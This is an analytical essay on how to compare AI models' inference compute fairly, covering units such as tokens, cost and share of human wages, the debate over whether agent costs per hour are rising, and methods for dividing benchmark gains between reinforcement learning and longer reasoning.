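Matching operations accounts for the difference in model size. This is hard for outsiders because most leading developers don't publish active parameter counts, and long runs need a separate estimate for attention. The choice of unit also affects how much of a gain is attributed to pretraining. A developer who pretrains a larger model also increases the work done on every token at inference. Matching tokens counts the whole benefit of the larger size as a pretraining gain, while matching operations counts part of it as an inference gain. Either is defensible, but an analyst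 who divides a capability gain between pretraining and inference has to state which unit was matched.

### Money

Customers care about cost, and comparing models by cost can give a very different ratio from comparing them by tokens. In Epoch AI's example, o4-mini at high effort needed about 43 million output tokens to reach roughly 27% on FrontierMath in April 2025. GPT-5.2 at low effort reached the same score in December with about 5 million. GPT-5.2 used almost nine times fewer tokens but cost only about three times less, because each of its output tokens was about three times as expensive.

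A price also depends on things unrelated to computation, such as the seller's margin and how urgently the customer wants the answer. For a million output tokens from GPT-5.5, OpenAI charges $30 at the standard rate, $15 for slower batch processing and $75 for priority processing. If scores rise 10 points per tenfold increase in compute, the same model given the same budget would score 7 points higher at the lowest of these prices than at the highest.

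GPT-5.5 cost twice as much per token as its predecessor, GPT-5.4, but OpenAI argued that it partly offset this by using fewer tokens. Summerville (2026), in *GPT-5.5 Price Increase*, checked the claim with request logs from OpenRouter, a service that routes users' requests to many companies' models. He followed users who had mostly used GPT-5.4 and then switched to GPT-5.5. Their average cost per million tokens rose by 49% to 92%, depending on prompt length. The median answer became 19% to 34% shorter for prompts above 10,000 tokens, but 52% longer for prompts of 2,000 to 10,000 tokens.

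Summerville's data cover single requests over a few days, but a finished task can take hundreds of requests. OpenAI reports a test by the security company Irregular that compared the same two models on whole tasks and had the opposite result. On a set of 11 long attack scenarios, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 26% of attempts on average and GPT-5.4 in 9%, and the cost per success fell by a factor of 2.7. Multiplying cost per success by the success rate gives a cost per attempt about 7% higher for GPT-5.5. Since its tokens cost twice as much, it probably used about half as many per attempt. The calculation is rough because it combines averages over very different challenges, but it shows how a model with more expensive tokens can cost about the same per attempt and far less per success.

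### Elapsed time

Matching elapsed time makes sense when there is a deadline, but it also favors models that are served faster. OpenAI reports that dividing work among its chips more efficiently raised token generation speeds by more than 20%, and it sells a mode of GPT-5.5 that runs 1.5 times as fast for 2.5 times the price. In a test with a fixed time limit, that mode lets the same model generate 50% more tokens, which adds about 2 points on a curve with a slope of 10.

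According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), GPT-5.5 Pro is the same underlying model as GPT-5.5, run with parallel test-time compute. Its tokens cost six times as much as GPT-5.5's. An evaluator who only timed the answers could miss most of the extra computation because it runs in parallel.

### GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 at the same effort setting

OpenAI compared GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.4 at the same named setting, extra-high effort. GPT-5.5 scored 82.7% to GPT-5.4's 75.1% on TerminalBench, 73.1% to 68.5% on an internal test of long programming tasks, and 58.6% to 57.7% on SWE-Bench Pro. It used fewer tokens on all three, so it had less inference compute despite the shared setting, and the published gaps probably understate its lead at equal tokens.

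As a rough calculation, suppose GPT-5.5 used 30% fewer tokens on TerminalBench and the score rises by 9.2 points per tenfold increase in tokens, the average from the tests by McFadyen and colleagues. At equal tokens, its lead would grow from 7.6 points to about 9.0. At equal cost, the lead would shrink to about 6.3, because GPT-5.5 costs twice as much per token and its run would still have cost 1.4 times as much.

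The small gap on SWE-Bench Pro is a reason to also compare how many tokens each model needs to reach the same score. At large budgets, the average gain on that benchmark was only about 1 point per tenfold increase in tokens. If GPT-5.4 were on a curve that flat, it would need about eight times as many tokens to make up the 0.9-point gap. But the gap could also be noise, and then the eightfold figure would mean nothing, because on a nearly flat curve a small error in the score produces a huge error in the token ratio.

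Noam Brown, who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, argued in a 2026 conference talk, *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, that single-number benchmarks obscure trends in capability and safety, and proposed evaluating models with capability curves instead. OpenAI's own scores for the Pro versions of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 illustrate the problem. The table assumes that GPT-5.4 Pro has the same relationship to GPT-5.4 as GPT-5.5 Pro has to GPT-5.5.

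| Benchmark | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | Lead | GPT-5.4 Pro | GPT-5.5 Pro | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, hardest tier | 27.1 | 35.4 | 8.3 | 38.0 | 39.6 | 1.6 |
| FrontierMath, other tiers | 47.6 | 51.7 | 4.1 | 50.0 | 52.4 | 2.4 |
| BrowseComp (web research) | 82.7 | 84.4 | 1.7 | 89.3 | 90.1 | 0.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 52.1 | 52.2 | 0.1 | 58.7 | 57.2 | −1.5 |
| GeneBench (genetics data) | 19.0 | 25.0 | 6.0 | 25.6 | 33.2 | 7.6 |

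On the hardest FrontierMath problems, GPT-5.5 is far ahead of GPT-5.4 in the ordinary versions but almost level with it in the Pro versions. GPT-5.4 Pro, which uses parallel compute, also beats the ordinary GPT-5.5, which doesn't. That tier has only about 50 problems, so each is worth about 2 points. GeneBench shows the opposite pattern. Still, a reader who compared only the ordinary versions, or only the Pro versions, would misjudge how much the new model had improved on at least one benchmark.

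AISI compared the two models on its expert-level cyber tasks, with a limit of 50 million tokens per attempt. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 66.7% of single attempts and GPT-5.4 in 52.4%. With five attempts per task, the figures were 90.5% and 71.4%. These leads of 14 and 19 points are larger than most of those in OpenAI's tables, but the margins of error are 13 to 20 points either side. Giving both models the same token limit therefore does not by itself make the comparison precise.

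Effort labels are even less reliable across longer gaps between models. In Epoch AI's FrontierMath example, the older model needed "high" to reach a score that the newer one reached on "low". Developers also retrain models to reason more briefly, as Anthropic did between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4, so the same label can mean a smaller budget in the newer model. Comparing models at the same named setting is fair for judging products as customers will use them, but it doesn't hold the amount of computation fixed.

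### Share of human cost

An evaluator can also set the budget as a share of what a skilled person would charge for the task. If both models attempt the same task, this gives them equal amounts of money, since the human cost is the same for both. The two methods differ only when the tasks differ in length, because a fixed sum that is generous for a ten-minute task is tight for a ten-day one, while a fixed share grows with the task.

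In the discussion of *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a post about software engineering (SWE), the author suggests budgets between 1% and 100% of human cost, depending on the task. For an eight-hour task at $120 an hour, the budget would be between $9.60 and $960, which buys between about 0.5 million and 55 million tokens at GPT-5.5's prices, assuming equal amounts of input and output.

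The agent's cost as a share of the human's depends on the human's time and wage, neither of which has anything to do with the model. The time is often an estimate, particularly for tasks that take days, and if it is off by a factor of two, so is the share. Wages also vary, and an agent that costs 20% as much as an engineer paid $120 an hour costs 80% as much as one paid $30.

### Are frontier agents becoming more expensive per hour?

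The choice between money and share of human cost is at the centre of a dispute about METR's time horizons. The 50% time horizon of leading models has grown exponentially, and so has the inference compute they use. Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), asked whether the models were also becoming more expensive for each hour of human work they could do. He defined

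hourly cost = cost of a task at the model's 50% time horizon / length of that horizon

If hourly cost rises, the METR trend describes what is possible with increasing spending, and what is practical falls further behind. Ord couldn't use METR's total spending to find out whether it does, because METR runs each model until its performance levels off and sometimes far beyond. Instead, he used a chart from METR's report on GPT-5 that plots the horizon each model achieves against the spending allowed per task, with both axes logarithmic.

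On such a chart, every line of constant hourly cost has a slope of 1. Ord defined a model's sweet spot as the point where its curve just touches one of these lines, which is where its hourly cost is lowest. He defined the saturation point as the point where the curve's slope has fallen to 0.1, so that spending 10% more lengthens the horizon by only 1%.

Hourly costs at the sweet spots ranged from $0.40 for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $40 for o3, compared with $120 for a human engineer. Costs were much higher near the plateaus, reaching $13 an hour for Grok 4 and $350 for o3. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour for 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour for two-hour tasks. Its cost per task therefore rose from about $10 to $240, or roughly 25 times as much for tasks 2.7 times as long.

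Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs, both at the sweet spot and at saturation. Ord considered this moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially. He acknowledged that the chart covered few models, that he had calculated no trend line or correlation, and that METR had estimated the costs of OpenAI's newer models from o1's prices, which could make the estimates several times too high. Some models also gave no answer until the last moment, so their curves stayed flat and then jumped.

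Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research objected to Ord's framing of the problem in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* (2026), which separated two reasons for rising inference costs. A model may be doing larger tasks, which would also cost more if a person did them, or it may be using more compute relative to the human cost of the same task. He argued that only the second should count as inference scaling, because only that brings AI labour closer to being too expensive to use.

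Suppose a new model doubles both the time horizon and the cost per task. Its cost as a share of human cost stays the same, so the same improvement could happen again without making the model less competitive. If doubling the horizon takes eight times the compute, which Greenblatt thought plausible for some easily checked tasks, that share rises fourfold, and two or three such steps could eliminate most of the model's cost advantage. He suspected that most progress in 2025 was of the affordable kind, with exceptions such as the gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad. He illustrated the argument with invented data, so although it clarifies the question, it does not show how much of the progress was affordable.

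Ord replied on the same day that Greenblatt was "on to something", but doubted that he had drawn the line in the right place. In METR's data, some curves initially rose much faster than Greenblatt assumed, with the horizon growing as roughly the fifth power of compute. The curves of o1, o3 and GPT-5 also crossed, so the newer model was not cheaper at every task length. Even where a newer model did better at every budget, its hourly cost could be higher at the sweet spot and at saturation.

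Greenblatt answered that METR's curves show what happens when an evaluator cuts off a run that had a large budget, not the best a model can do at each budget. An agent that leaves part of the task until its budget is almost gone will score very poorly at lower limits, even if it could have worked more efficiently if told to. This point, which Ord accepted the next day, especially weakens claims about hourly cost at small budgets.

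### Redwood's test on METR's data

In a follow-up, Redwood Research measured the costs directly. For each model, Redwood selected tasks that the model had completed and that were 0.79 to 1.29 times as long as its 50% time horizon. It estimated the cost of each successful run from its token count and divided by the human cost of the task. The median ratio for current frontier models was about 3%, with no upward trend as horizons grew from minutes to hours. The same held at the 80% horizon, although o1-preview and o1 were noticeably more expensive there.

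The follow-up also tested whether progress would have been slower under a spending cap. It fitted one curve to the probability that a model completes a task of length h, and another to the probability that a completed task costs less than a fraction c of the human price. The affordable horizon is the longest h for which

P(success at h) × P(cost below c × human cost, given success at h) ≥ 50%

From 2024 onwards, the affordable horizon doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months, whether cost was capped at a quarter, an eighth or a thirty-second of human cost, or not capped. The tightest cap, about 3% of human cost, is close to the median cost of a success, so it excludes many successes. It also excludes some models entirely, so the trend under that cap depends on the cheaper models.

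Ord's much higher figures came mainly from dividing a spending limit by a time horizon. METR finds a model's horizon by fitting a curve to successes and failures on tasks of all lengths, so successes on very long tasks raise it. The spending limit must cover the cost of those long tasks, but Ord's calculation divides it by the shorter horizon. For GPT-5, the limit reflected the cost of a four-hour task but was divided by a horizon of 1.6 hours. The median successful run on tasks of one to two hours cost $1.29, while reaching a horizon in that range under Ord's method requires a limit of at least $10.

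The follow-up estimates that this method overstates hourly costs by a factor of 9 to 64. That range comes from a simplified version of the method, which uses the spending needed to reach 95% of a model's full horizon instead of Ord's saturation point, so it isn't an exact correction of his published numbers. The variation is more damaging than the size of the error, because a constant factor would leave the trend intact, but one that varies sevenfold between models could create or hide a trend.

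The follow-up has weaknesses of its own. Its main figures leave out failed runs, and a user has to pay for those too. With a success rate p, the average cost per success is

cost of a successful run + cost of a failed run × (1 − p)/p

At the 50% horizon, there is on average one failed run for every success. If failures cost as much as successes, a completed task costs 6% of the human price instead of 3%. If failures cost ten times as much because the agent keeps going until it reaches its limit, the figure is 33%, not counting the time someone spends checking the results. Including failed runs raised the medians for o1-preview, o1 and o3, but there was still no upward trend.

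The prices are estimates as well. METR's data give only total tokens for each run, so the analysis used the average of each model's input and output prices. Agents often read far more tokens than they write, so this method probably overstates many costs. At GPT-5.5's rates, for example, a run with 95% input tokens costs $6.25 per million tokens, while the simple average is $17.50. For a few older models, the analysis used their successors' prices. METR also used different scaffolds for different models, which changes how many tokens they need. The successful runs may also be on the cheaper tasks at each length.

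Most of these errors would create a false trend only if they grew or shrank steadily with each generation. Even if the true level were ten times the estimated 3%, it would still be less than a third of human cost. On METR's tasks, the follow-up is therefore better evidence than Ord's reading of a single chart. Ord commented on a draft but does not appear to have published a reply. His broader concern remains unresolved for work that METR's tasks don't represent and for what models achieve with the largest budgets.

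Spending can also grow while the share stays constant. If horizons double every 3.0 to 3.3 months and the share stays at 3%, the cost of one task at the horizon grows by a factor of 12 to 16 each year. At an engineer's wage of $120 an hour, a two-hour task costs about $7 at first, and the 32-hour task at the horizon a year later could cost $115. That is still far less than the $3,840 an employer would have paid an engineer for the work. But anyone forecasting demand for chips has to account for the growth in total spending, to the extent that falling prices don't offset it.

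### How tokens grow with human working time

Greenblatt's argument assumes that longer tasks need more tokens roughly in proportion to their length. AISI's data, in which tokens grow as human working time h to the power α, with α between 0.7 and 1.0, support this. The share of human cost changes as

share of human cost ∝ price per token × h^(α − 1)

The share is the same at every task length if α = 1, and it halves when a task becomes ten times as long if α = 0.7. Neither value gives a reason to expect longer tasks to become less affordable at a constant price per token.

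The data cover models released between March 2023 and April 2026, with 20 tested on METR's software tasks and 11 on AISI's cyber tasks. The analysis uses the successful run with the fewest tokens by any model, so it estimates the minimum a task requires, not what a typical run uses. It may also understate α. Long tasks that need more tokens than the evaluators allowed never appear among the successes, so the long tasks in the data likely need unusually few tokens for their length.

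AISI also gives a rough guide of thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour and billions for a week. Taken literally, this means token use rises much faster with task length than AISI's estimate of α implies. Under that estimate, an hour-long task should need 18 to 60 times as many tokens as a one-minute task, but the guide suggests about a thousand times as many. If the guide were accurate, longer tasks would cost a rising share of the human wage, as Ord feared. The estimate of α comes from a fit to the data and is safer to use in calculations, although it has been tested only on software and cyber tasks.

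A single token cap is stricter for longer tasks, which exhaust it first. No model completed The Last Ones, a simulated network attack that AISI estimates would take an expert 20 hours, with a budget below 30 million tokens. An allowance of 3 million tokens per hour of human work would give that task 60 million tokens and a ten-minute task 500,000. Both models would still get equal tokens on each task, and neither would fail long tasks merely because the evaluator chose a cap that suited short ones.

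### Matching the unit to the question

The best unit is whatever is scarce in the situation that the forecast concerns.

| Question | Hold equal | Main thing to check |
|---|---|---|
| Has the model itself improved? | Tokens on each task, with the same scaffold | Whether the new model does more work per token |
| How much more does it achieve with the same amount of computation? | Operations | Active parameters and attention |
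| Is it worth buying? | Money, compared by cost per success | Failed runs, and the date and type of price |
| Can it finish before a deadline? | Elapsed time | Serving speed and parallel attempts |
| Can it compete with paid workers on longer tasks? | Share of human cost | Wages, estimated human times and failed runs |
| What will customers notice after an upgrade? | The default or named setting | Tokens used by each model |

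Some questions don't need a matched budget. A safety test modelled on a well-funded attacker, for example, should give each model as much inference compute as it can use and record the amount. For the attribution question, it is usually best to match tokens first, because outsiders can control them, and then to match operations if the parameter counts are public. If inference accounts for 6 points of a jump when compute is matched in one unit and 11 when it is matched in the other, as in the example with the two hypothetical models, the analyst should report a range of 6 to 11 points and explain the difference.

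## Splitting a jump between reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

Because RL lengthens a model's reasoning, a reasoning model usually differs from its predecessor in both training and inference compute. Separating their effects takes four measurements, and public data rarely include all four, so estimates can differ widely. Two analyses used the same data on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet models, but one attributed about half of the improvement to longer reasoning and the other attributed as much as 92%.

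### The four-cell design

The evaluator runs the model before and after RL, each time with a short and a long token budget.

| | Short budget | Long budget |
|---|---|---|
| Before RL | a | b |
| After RL | c | d |

A launch announcement typically compares a with d, and two routes lead from one to the other. Adding RL first credits RL with c − a and longer reasoning with d − c. Lengthening the budget first credits longer reasoning with b − a and RL with d − b. The routes agree only if RL adds the same number of points at both budgets. The difference between them is the interaction:

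interaction = d − b − c + a

A positive interaction means RL and longer reasoning make each other more effective. A negative one means they partly replace each other, for example because either alone would bring the model close to a perfect score.

The budgets should count the tokens a model used, not the tokens it was allowed. In the multiple-choice tests of *ReasonLab* (2026), models at medium effort used between 590 and 1,611 reasoning tokens per question, or 7% to 20% of their limit, so raising the limit would change nothing.

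This causes the most trouble in cell b, because a model without reasoning training tends to stop after a short answer however large its token allowance. The evaluator can simply allow the old model to write more. Then b will be close to a, and the result will describe what users of the old model would have experienced. Or the evaluator can make the model use the tokens, through repeated attempts or instructions to check its work. This is a better test of what RL added, because both models then use comparable amounts of compute.

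### Epoch AI's compute-equivalent gain

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, announced in February 2025, can answer with or without "extended thinking". According to Interconnects' *Claude 3.7 thonks and what's next for inference-time scaling*, it was the first model that Anthropic explicitly trained to improve its performance by using more inference tokens. Comparing it with its predecessor, the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, gives a rough picture of performance before and after reasoning training.

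Epoch AI's Anson Ho and Arden Berg (2025) measured the improvement as a compute-equivalent gain (CEG), the factor by which pretraining compute would have to grow to give the same improvement. They took a family of models and fitted an S-shaped curve f that links pretraining compute to benchmark score. They then found the compute at which this curve reaches the reasoning model's score, and divided it by the older model's compute:

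CEG = f⁻¹(score of the reasoning model) / pretraining compute of the older model

If the older model used 10^25 operations, for example, and the curve reaches the reasoning model's score at 9 × 10^25, the CEG is 9. They estimated a CEG of roughly 9 for OpenAI's o1 relative to GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond. They thought the reasoning models had probably needed less than 20% more training compute than their predecessors, which is very little for a gain of that size.

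For the two Claude models, the estimates ranged from 1 to 100, with a central value of about 10. To split this gain, Ho and Berg divided the CEG with extended thinking by the CEG without it. They found a roughly even split. Because the two parts multiply, an even split of a tenfold gain means a factor of about 3.2 for each.

Ho and Berg called their estimates highly uncertain. They had few models to fit, and their curve did not account for improvements in pretraining algorithms, which could make the CEG too low. The gain also varied between benchmarks. With the largest thinking budget, it was four times higher on a mock AIME than on GPQA Diamond. Reasoning models showed essentially no improvement on about a tenth of the benchmarks Epoch AI could check.

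*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that measured compute-equivalent gains depend strongly on the scale of compute and on the reference model. A tenfold gain over Claude 3.5 Sonnet therefore can't be used to predict how much the same training would add to a much larger model.

### Ord's trend line

Ord used the same Epoch AI data but plotted scores against output tokens. He drew a trend line through the points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and measured how far Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell below it. This gap estimates c − a, the gain from RL at the old model's answer length. The rest of the jump comes from moving along the line to longer answers.

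| Benchmark | RL at the old length (points) | Longer reasoning (points) | Share due to longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (competition problems) | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

The longest answers used about 30 times as many tokens as the old model's answers on MATH, and more than ten times as many on GPQA Diamond. The questions stayed the same, so the extra tokens count as inference scaling under both Greenblatt's and Ord's definitions.

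The straight line exaggerates the result on the mock AIME. Capability curves flatten near the bottom of the scale, so the line puts c too low and attributes too little of the gain to RL. Ord acknowledged this, but reported that whatever S-shaped curve he fitted, the RL gain remained substantially smaller than the gain from longer reasoning.

### Why the two analyses disagree

Both analyses add RL first and longer reasoning second, so the order can't explain the disagreement. The units explain part of it. Ord divided percentage points, while Ho and Berg divided a multiplier of pretraining compute. If their curve is a plain logistic function running from 0% to 100%, the logarithm of compute rises in a straight line with the log-odds of the score p:

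log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

Splitting the CEG into factors then gives the same shares as splitting the gain in log-odds. A percentage point changes the log-odds more near 0% or 100% than near 50%. For example, a rise from 5% to 9% adds 0.63, while a rise from 50% to 54% adds only 0.16.

Suppose the old model scored 5% on the mock AIME. Ord's figures then put the new model at 9% with short answers and 54% with long ones. RL accounts for 8% of the gain from 5% to 54% when it is measured in percentage points, but 20% when it is measured in log-odds. The choice of scale can also make little difference. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) divided improvements in image recognition among algorithms, compute and data, and switching to log-odds changed the shares by less than 3 percentage points.

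The other cause is the "thinking off" setting. Ho and Berg treated Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended thinking as a model that had the RL but not the longer reasoning. But it produced two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Ho and Berg cited this as a reason for caution, while Ord counted the extra tokens as inference.

On MATH, the choice makes a large difference. A gain of 28 points from 30 times as many tokens is about 19 points per tenfold increase, so two to three times as many tokens add 6 to 9 points. With thinking off, the new model would therefore lead the old one by 12 to 15 points. Crediting that whole lead to RL would give it 34% to 44% of the jump, compared with 18% under Ord's method. On this benchmark, the tokens written with thinking off could explain most of the gap between Ord's result and an even split.

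### How much reasoning remains with thinking off

Experiments on open models show that switching thinking off often leaves a good deal of reasoning in the visible answer. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*, trained several versions of one 7-billion-parameter base model. One learned only from direct answers, and a hybrid learned from both direct answers and long reasoning. On 500 competition problems, the direct version wrote 430 tokens per answer and scored 53%. The hybrid with thinking off wrote 2,971 tokens per answer and scored 77%. With thinking on, it wrote 4,539, so switching thinking off removed only about a third of its tokens.

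The amount left over depends on the training recipe. Wang and colleagues cut answers with thinking off from 1,085 to 585 tokens on the same problems, without losing accuracy, by changing the mix and order of the training data. A developer can therefore change how much a model writes with thinking off from one model to the next.

RL can also make a model reason at length again while its thinking mode is off. In *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B using RL with thinking switched off throughout. Its accuracy on 90 AIME problems rose from 17% to 43%, while its average answer grew from 2,700 to 7,200 tokens. Before this training, the model had scored 74% with thinking on, and the models in the experiment used 16,000 to 18,000 tokens in that mode.

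Under Ord's method, a straight line between the original model's scores in its two modes, plotted on a logarithmic token axis, passes through about 47% at 7,200 tokens. The trained model scored 43% at that length, so it did no better than the original model might have done with the same number of tokens. The line is rough because it rests on only two points, and each score comes from only 180 answers. Still, the apparent RL gain of 26 points with thinking off could come entirely from longer reasoning.

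Zhu and colleagues tested the cause of the improvement by changing the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing text. They found a small part of these activations that differs between thinking on and thinking off. When they replaced that part in the trained model with the original model's values, 75% of the improvement disappeared. To estimate c cleanly, an evaluator therefore has to count the tokens written with thinking off and correct for them, as Ord did.

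### The missing cell

Neither analysis of the Claude models includes b, the old model's score with a long budget. In Ord's MATH case, RL alone adds 6 points and both ingredients together add 34. If the old model would have gained x points from the long budget, the two routes give:

| Order | RL (points) | Longer reasoning (points) |
|---|---|---|
| RL first | 6 | 28 |
| Longer reasoning first | 34 − x | x |
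| Average of both orders | 20 − x/2 | 14 + x/2 |

The average over all possible orders is the Shapley value, which is used in game theory to divide a joint payoff among the players who produced it. The values of x below are illustrative because Ord's data don't measure x.

| Supposed gain x | Shapley share of RL | Shapley share of longer reasoning | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 14 | 28 |
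| 10 | 15 | 19 | 18 |
| 28 | 6 | 28 | 0 |

If the old model would have gained 10 points from longer reasoning, then longer reasoning is the larger contributor. If it would have gained nothing, RL is. The shares are equal if it would have gained 6 points. The Shapley value matches Ord's 82% on MATH only if the old model could have gained as much from the long reasoning budget as the new one did. If the old model would have gained nothing, averaging halves Ord's figure for longer reasoning on every benchmark, to 41% on MATH, 31% on GPQA Diamond and 46% on the mock AIME, so RL has the larger share on all three.

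*Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (Balachandran, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence about the missing cell. It tested the same two Claude models with five answers per question, and its best-of-five score is pass@5. 3SAT is a logic puzzle in which the model must find values that satisfy a set of conditions.

| Benchmark | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, average | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, best of five | Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking, average |
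|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 56.9 | 75.8 | 76.8 |
| AIME 2025 | 4.0 | 10.0 | 58.7 |
| 3SAT | 12.9 | 25.7 | 61.8 |

On GPQA Diamond, the old model scored 75.8% when given five attempts, almost as high as the new one. Balachandran and colleagues found the same for other models and concluded that simpler training methods could have produced the recent gains on this benchmark. But each question has four options, so random guessing would find the right answer within five tries 76% of the time (1 − 0.75⁵). The old model's score is therefore very weak evidence of what it could do with more compute.

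AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so lucky guesses are rare, and the old model gained only 6 points here from longer reasoning. Even if RL had added nothing at the short budget, the Shapley value would assign RL half of the remaining 48.7 points, or about 45% of the jump. Ord's method attributed 8% to RL on the similar mock exam.

Five attempts may still be far too few for a matched budget. On GPQA Diamond, the old model used about 270 tokens per answer and the new one 15,000 to 19,000, so equal tokens would have allowed roughly 55 to 70 attempts. On AIME 2025, GPT-4o's best-of-n score rose linearly with the logarithm of the number of attempts. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed the same pattern and gained 6 points with every fivefold increase, 25 attempts would raise its score to 16% and lower RL's minimum share to 39%. However, the best-of-five score overstates the old model's performance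 in one respect, because it assumes a perfect choice among the answers.

The missing cell can also vary greatly with difficulty. The same experiments included the travelling salesman problem, which involves finding the shortest route through a set of points. With many more attempts, GPT-4o went from 42% to 95% on small instances and nearly matched o1. On large instances, the extra attempts brought no significant improvement. A single value of b for a whole benchmark can therefore hide the difference between easy questions, where the old model only needed more attempts, and hard ones, where more attempts didn't help.

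### Gains that need both ingredients

If the old model gains nothing from a long budget, 28 of the 34 points on MATH appear only when the model has both the RL and the long budget, so no further experiment could show which of the two those points belong to. The Shapley value splits the 28 points equally between RL and the long budget. This is a reasonable convention because the shares always add up to the whole jump and factors with identical effects get identical shares.

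Other conventions are defensible. An analyst could credit all 28 points to RL, because anyone could have bought more tokens before RL but they wouldn't have helped. An analyst concerned with running costs could credit all 28 to longer reasoning, because the user pays for it on every task. A report should therefore publish the cells themselves along with any shares.

Many decisions don't require splitting the jump into shares. Someone who plans to run the new model with short answers needs d − c, the counterfactual contribution of inference, which is 28 points in Ord's case. Someone who wants to know how far the old model would trail the new one with the same long budget needs d − b, the counterfactual contribution of RL, which is 34 − x.

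Two forms of inference compute can also interact positively. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) combined written reasoning with a second pass of the model's internal representation through the same layers, and scores improved by more than the sum of the separate gains. The paper attributes this to written reasoning breaking a problem into steps while the second pass improves the representation behind each step.

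In *Thinking Leakage*, Liu and Honavar (2026) filled all four cells and found a small interaction. They trained three small open models with thinking switched off, using RL and two other methods. In place of the token budget, their second factor was how closely a model's activations resembled those of its thinking mode.

They first averaged the difference between the activations with thinking on and off. Adding some of this difference to the original model gave an estimate of b, and removing what the trained model had acquired gave an estimate of c. Across nine successfully trained versions, the removal eliminated 42% to 79% of the accuracy gain, and in those trained with RL it eliminated about half. The order barely affected the answer, since the interaction averaged 2.6 points in either direction.

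These models could already reason at length before the extra training, so the originals could use added reasoning almost as well as the trained versions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had no thinking mode, so its interaction with the long budget was probably much larger. The small interaction is a better guide to comparisons between two successive reasoning models. Even for those comparisons, the evidence comes from small models and competition mathematics, and Liu and Honavar point out that their method tracks only one direction in the activations and could miss other forms of reasoning.

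The interaction also depends on the scale. Suppose the old model scores 10%, or 20% with a long reasoning budget, 30% with RL and 49% with both. In percentage points, the long budget alone adds 10 and RL alone adds 20, so 9 points of the 39-point total gain are interaction. In log-odds, the separate gains are 0.81 and 1.35, and adding them takes the model from 10% to 49%, which leaves no interaction. An analyst who writes that RL and longer reasoning "reinforce each other" should state which scale they are using.

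### Three factors and eight cells

A new generation of models often has a new base model as well as more RL and longer reasoning. With two levels for each of these three factors, a table of every combination has eight cells. The scores below are invented.

| Pretraining | RL | Budget | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | Short | 20 |
| New | Old | Short | 28 |
| Old | New | Short | 25 |
| Old | Old | Long | 24 |
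| New | New | Short | 38 |
| New | Old | Long | 34 |
| Old | New | Long | 44 |
| New | New | Long | 62 |

The analyst can now introduce the changes in six different orders. RL comes first in two of them and last in two, and in the other two it follows either pretraining or the long budget. Its Shapley value is therefore

(25 − 20)/3 + (38 − 28)/6 + (44 − 24)/6 + (62 − 34)/3 = 16

The same calculation gives 12.5 points to pretraining and 13.5 to longer reasoning, which together with the new RL's average add up to the 42-point jump. The new RL accounts for 5 to 28 points depending on the order in which the three are added, so its average should appear with this range.

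*Algorithmic progress in computer vision* averaged over six orders in the same way. It attributed 42% of the improvement between AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition model, and the much later ViT-e to algorithms, 44% to compute and 15% to data. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) applied the method to text models. Both papers filled the cells with predictions from a formula fitted to many models, so their estimates of interactions are only as reliable as the formula.

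Outsiders can usually measure only four of the eight cells, by running the released old and new models at both budgets. The other four need models that mix old and new training, which usually only the developer can produce. With public models alone, outsiders can therefore separate the effect of longer reasoning from the effect of training as a whole, but they can't tell which part of the training was responsible.

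Treating pretraining and RL as a single factor also changes the Shapley shares. Suppose a 30-point gain appears only when new pretraining, new RL and a long reasoning budget are combined. With three factors, each gets 10 points, so the two training stages get 20 together. With two factors, training and reasoning budget, each gets 15. The share for longer reasoning rises from a third of the gain to half, although the scores are the same. Two analysts can compare their Shapley shares only if they use the same list of factors.

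### Hidden changes between public models

The main objection to both Claude analyses is that they assume the two models differ only in reasoning training. Ho and Berg considered this plausible because Anthropic described Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended thinking as an "upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet". But an upgrade could include a better base model, new fine-tuning data or other changes that Anthropic didn't disclose. If it did, comparing the two released models would misattribute the effects of these changes to RL or longer reasoning.

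Ord replied that hidden improvements to the base model would strengthen his conclusion. His method counts any improvement over the old model at the same reasoning length as an RL gain. If a better base model produced 3 of the 6 points on MATH, RL produced only the other 3, and longer reasoning looks even more important by comparison.

The reply works if the better base model raises scores equally at every answer length. But it might instead help the model use long reasoning, in which case some of the 28 points also depend on the base model. If, with the old base model, RL had added 5 points at the short length and longer reasoning another 20, longer reasoning would account for 80% of the gain, slightly below Ord's 82%. Correcting for a hidden base-model improvement therefore wouldn't necessarily strengthen his conclusion, although only a strong effect of this kind would overturn it.

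Earlier RL could matter more. If Anthropic had already used RL to improve the October 2024 model's reasoning, cell a includes some of RL's benefit, and the comparison measures only the additional RL's contribution. The comparison would then understate RL's importance.

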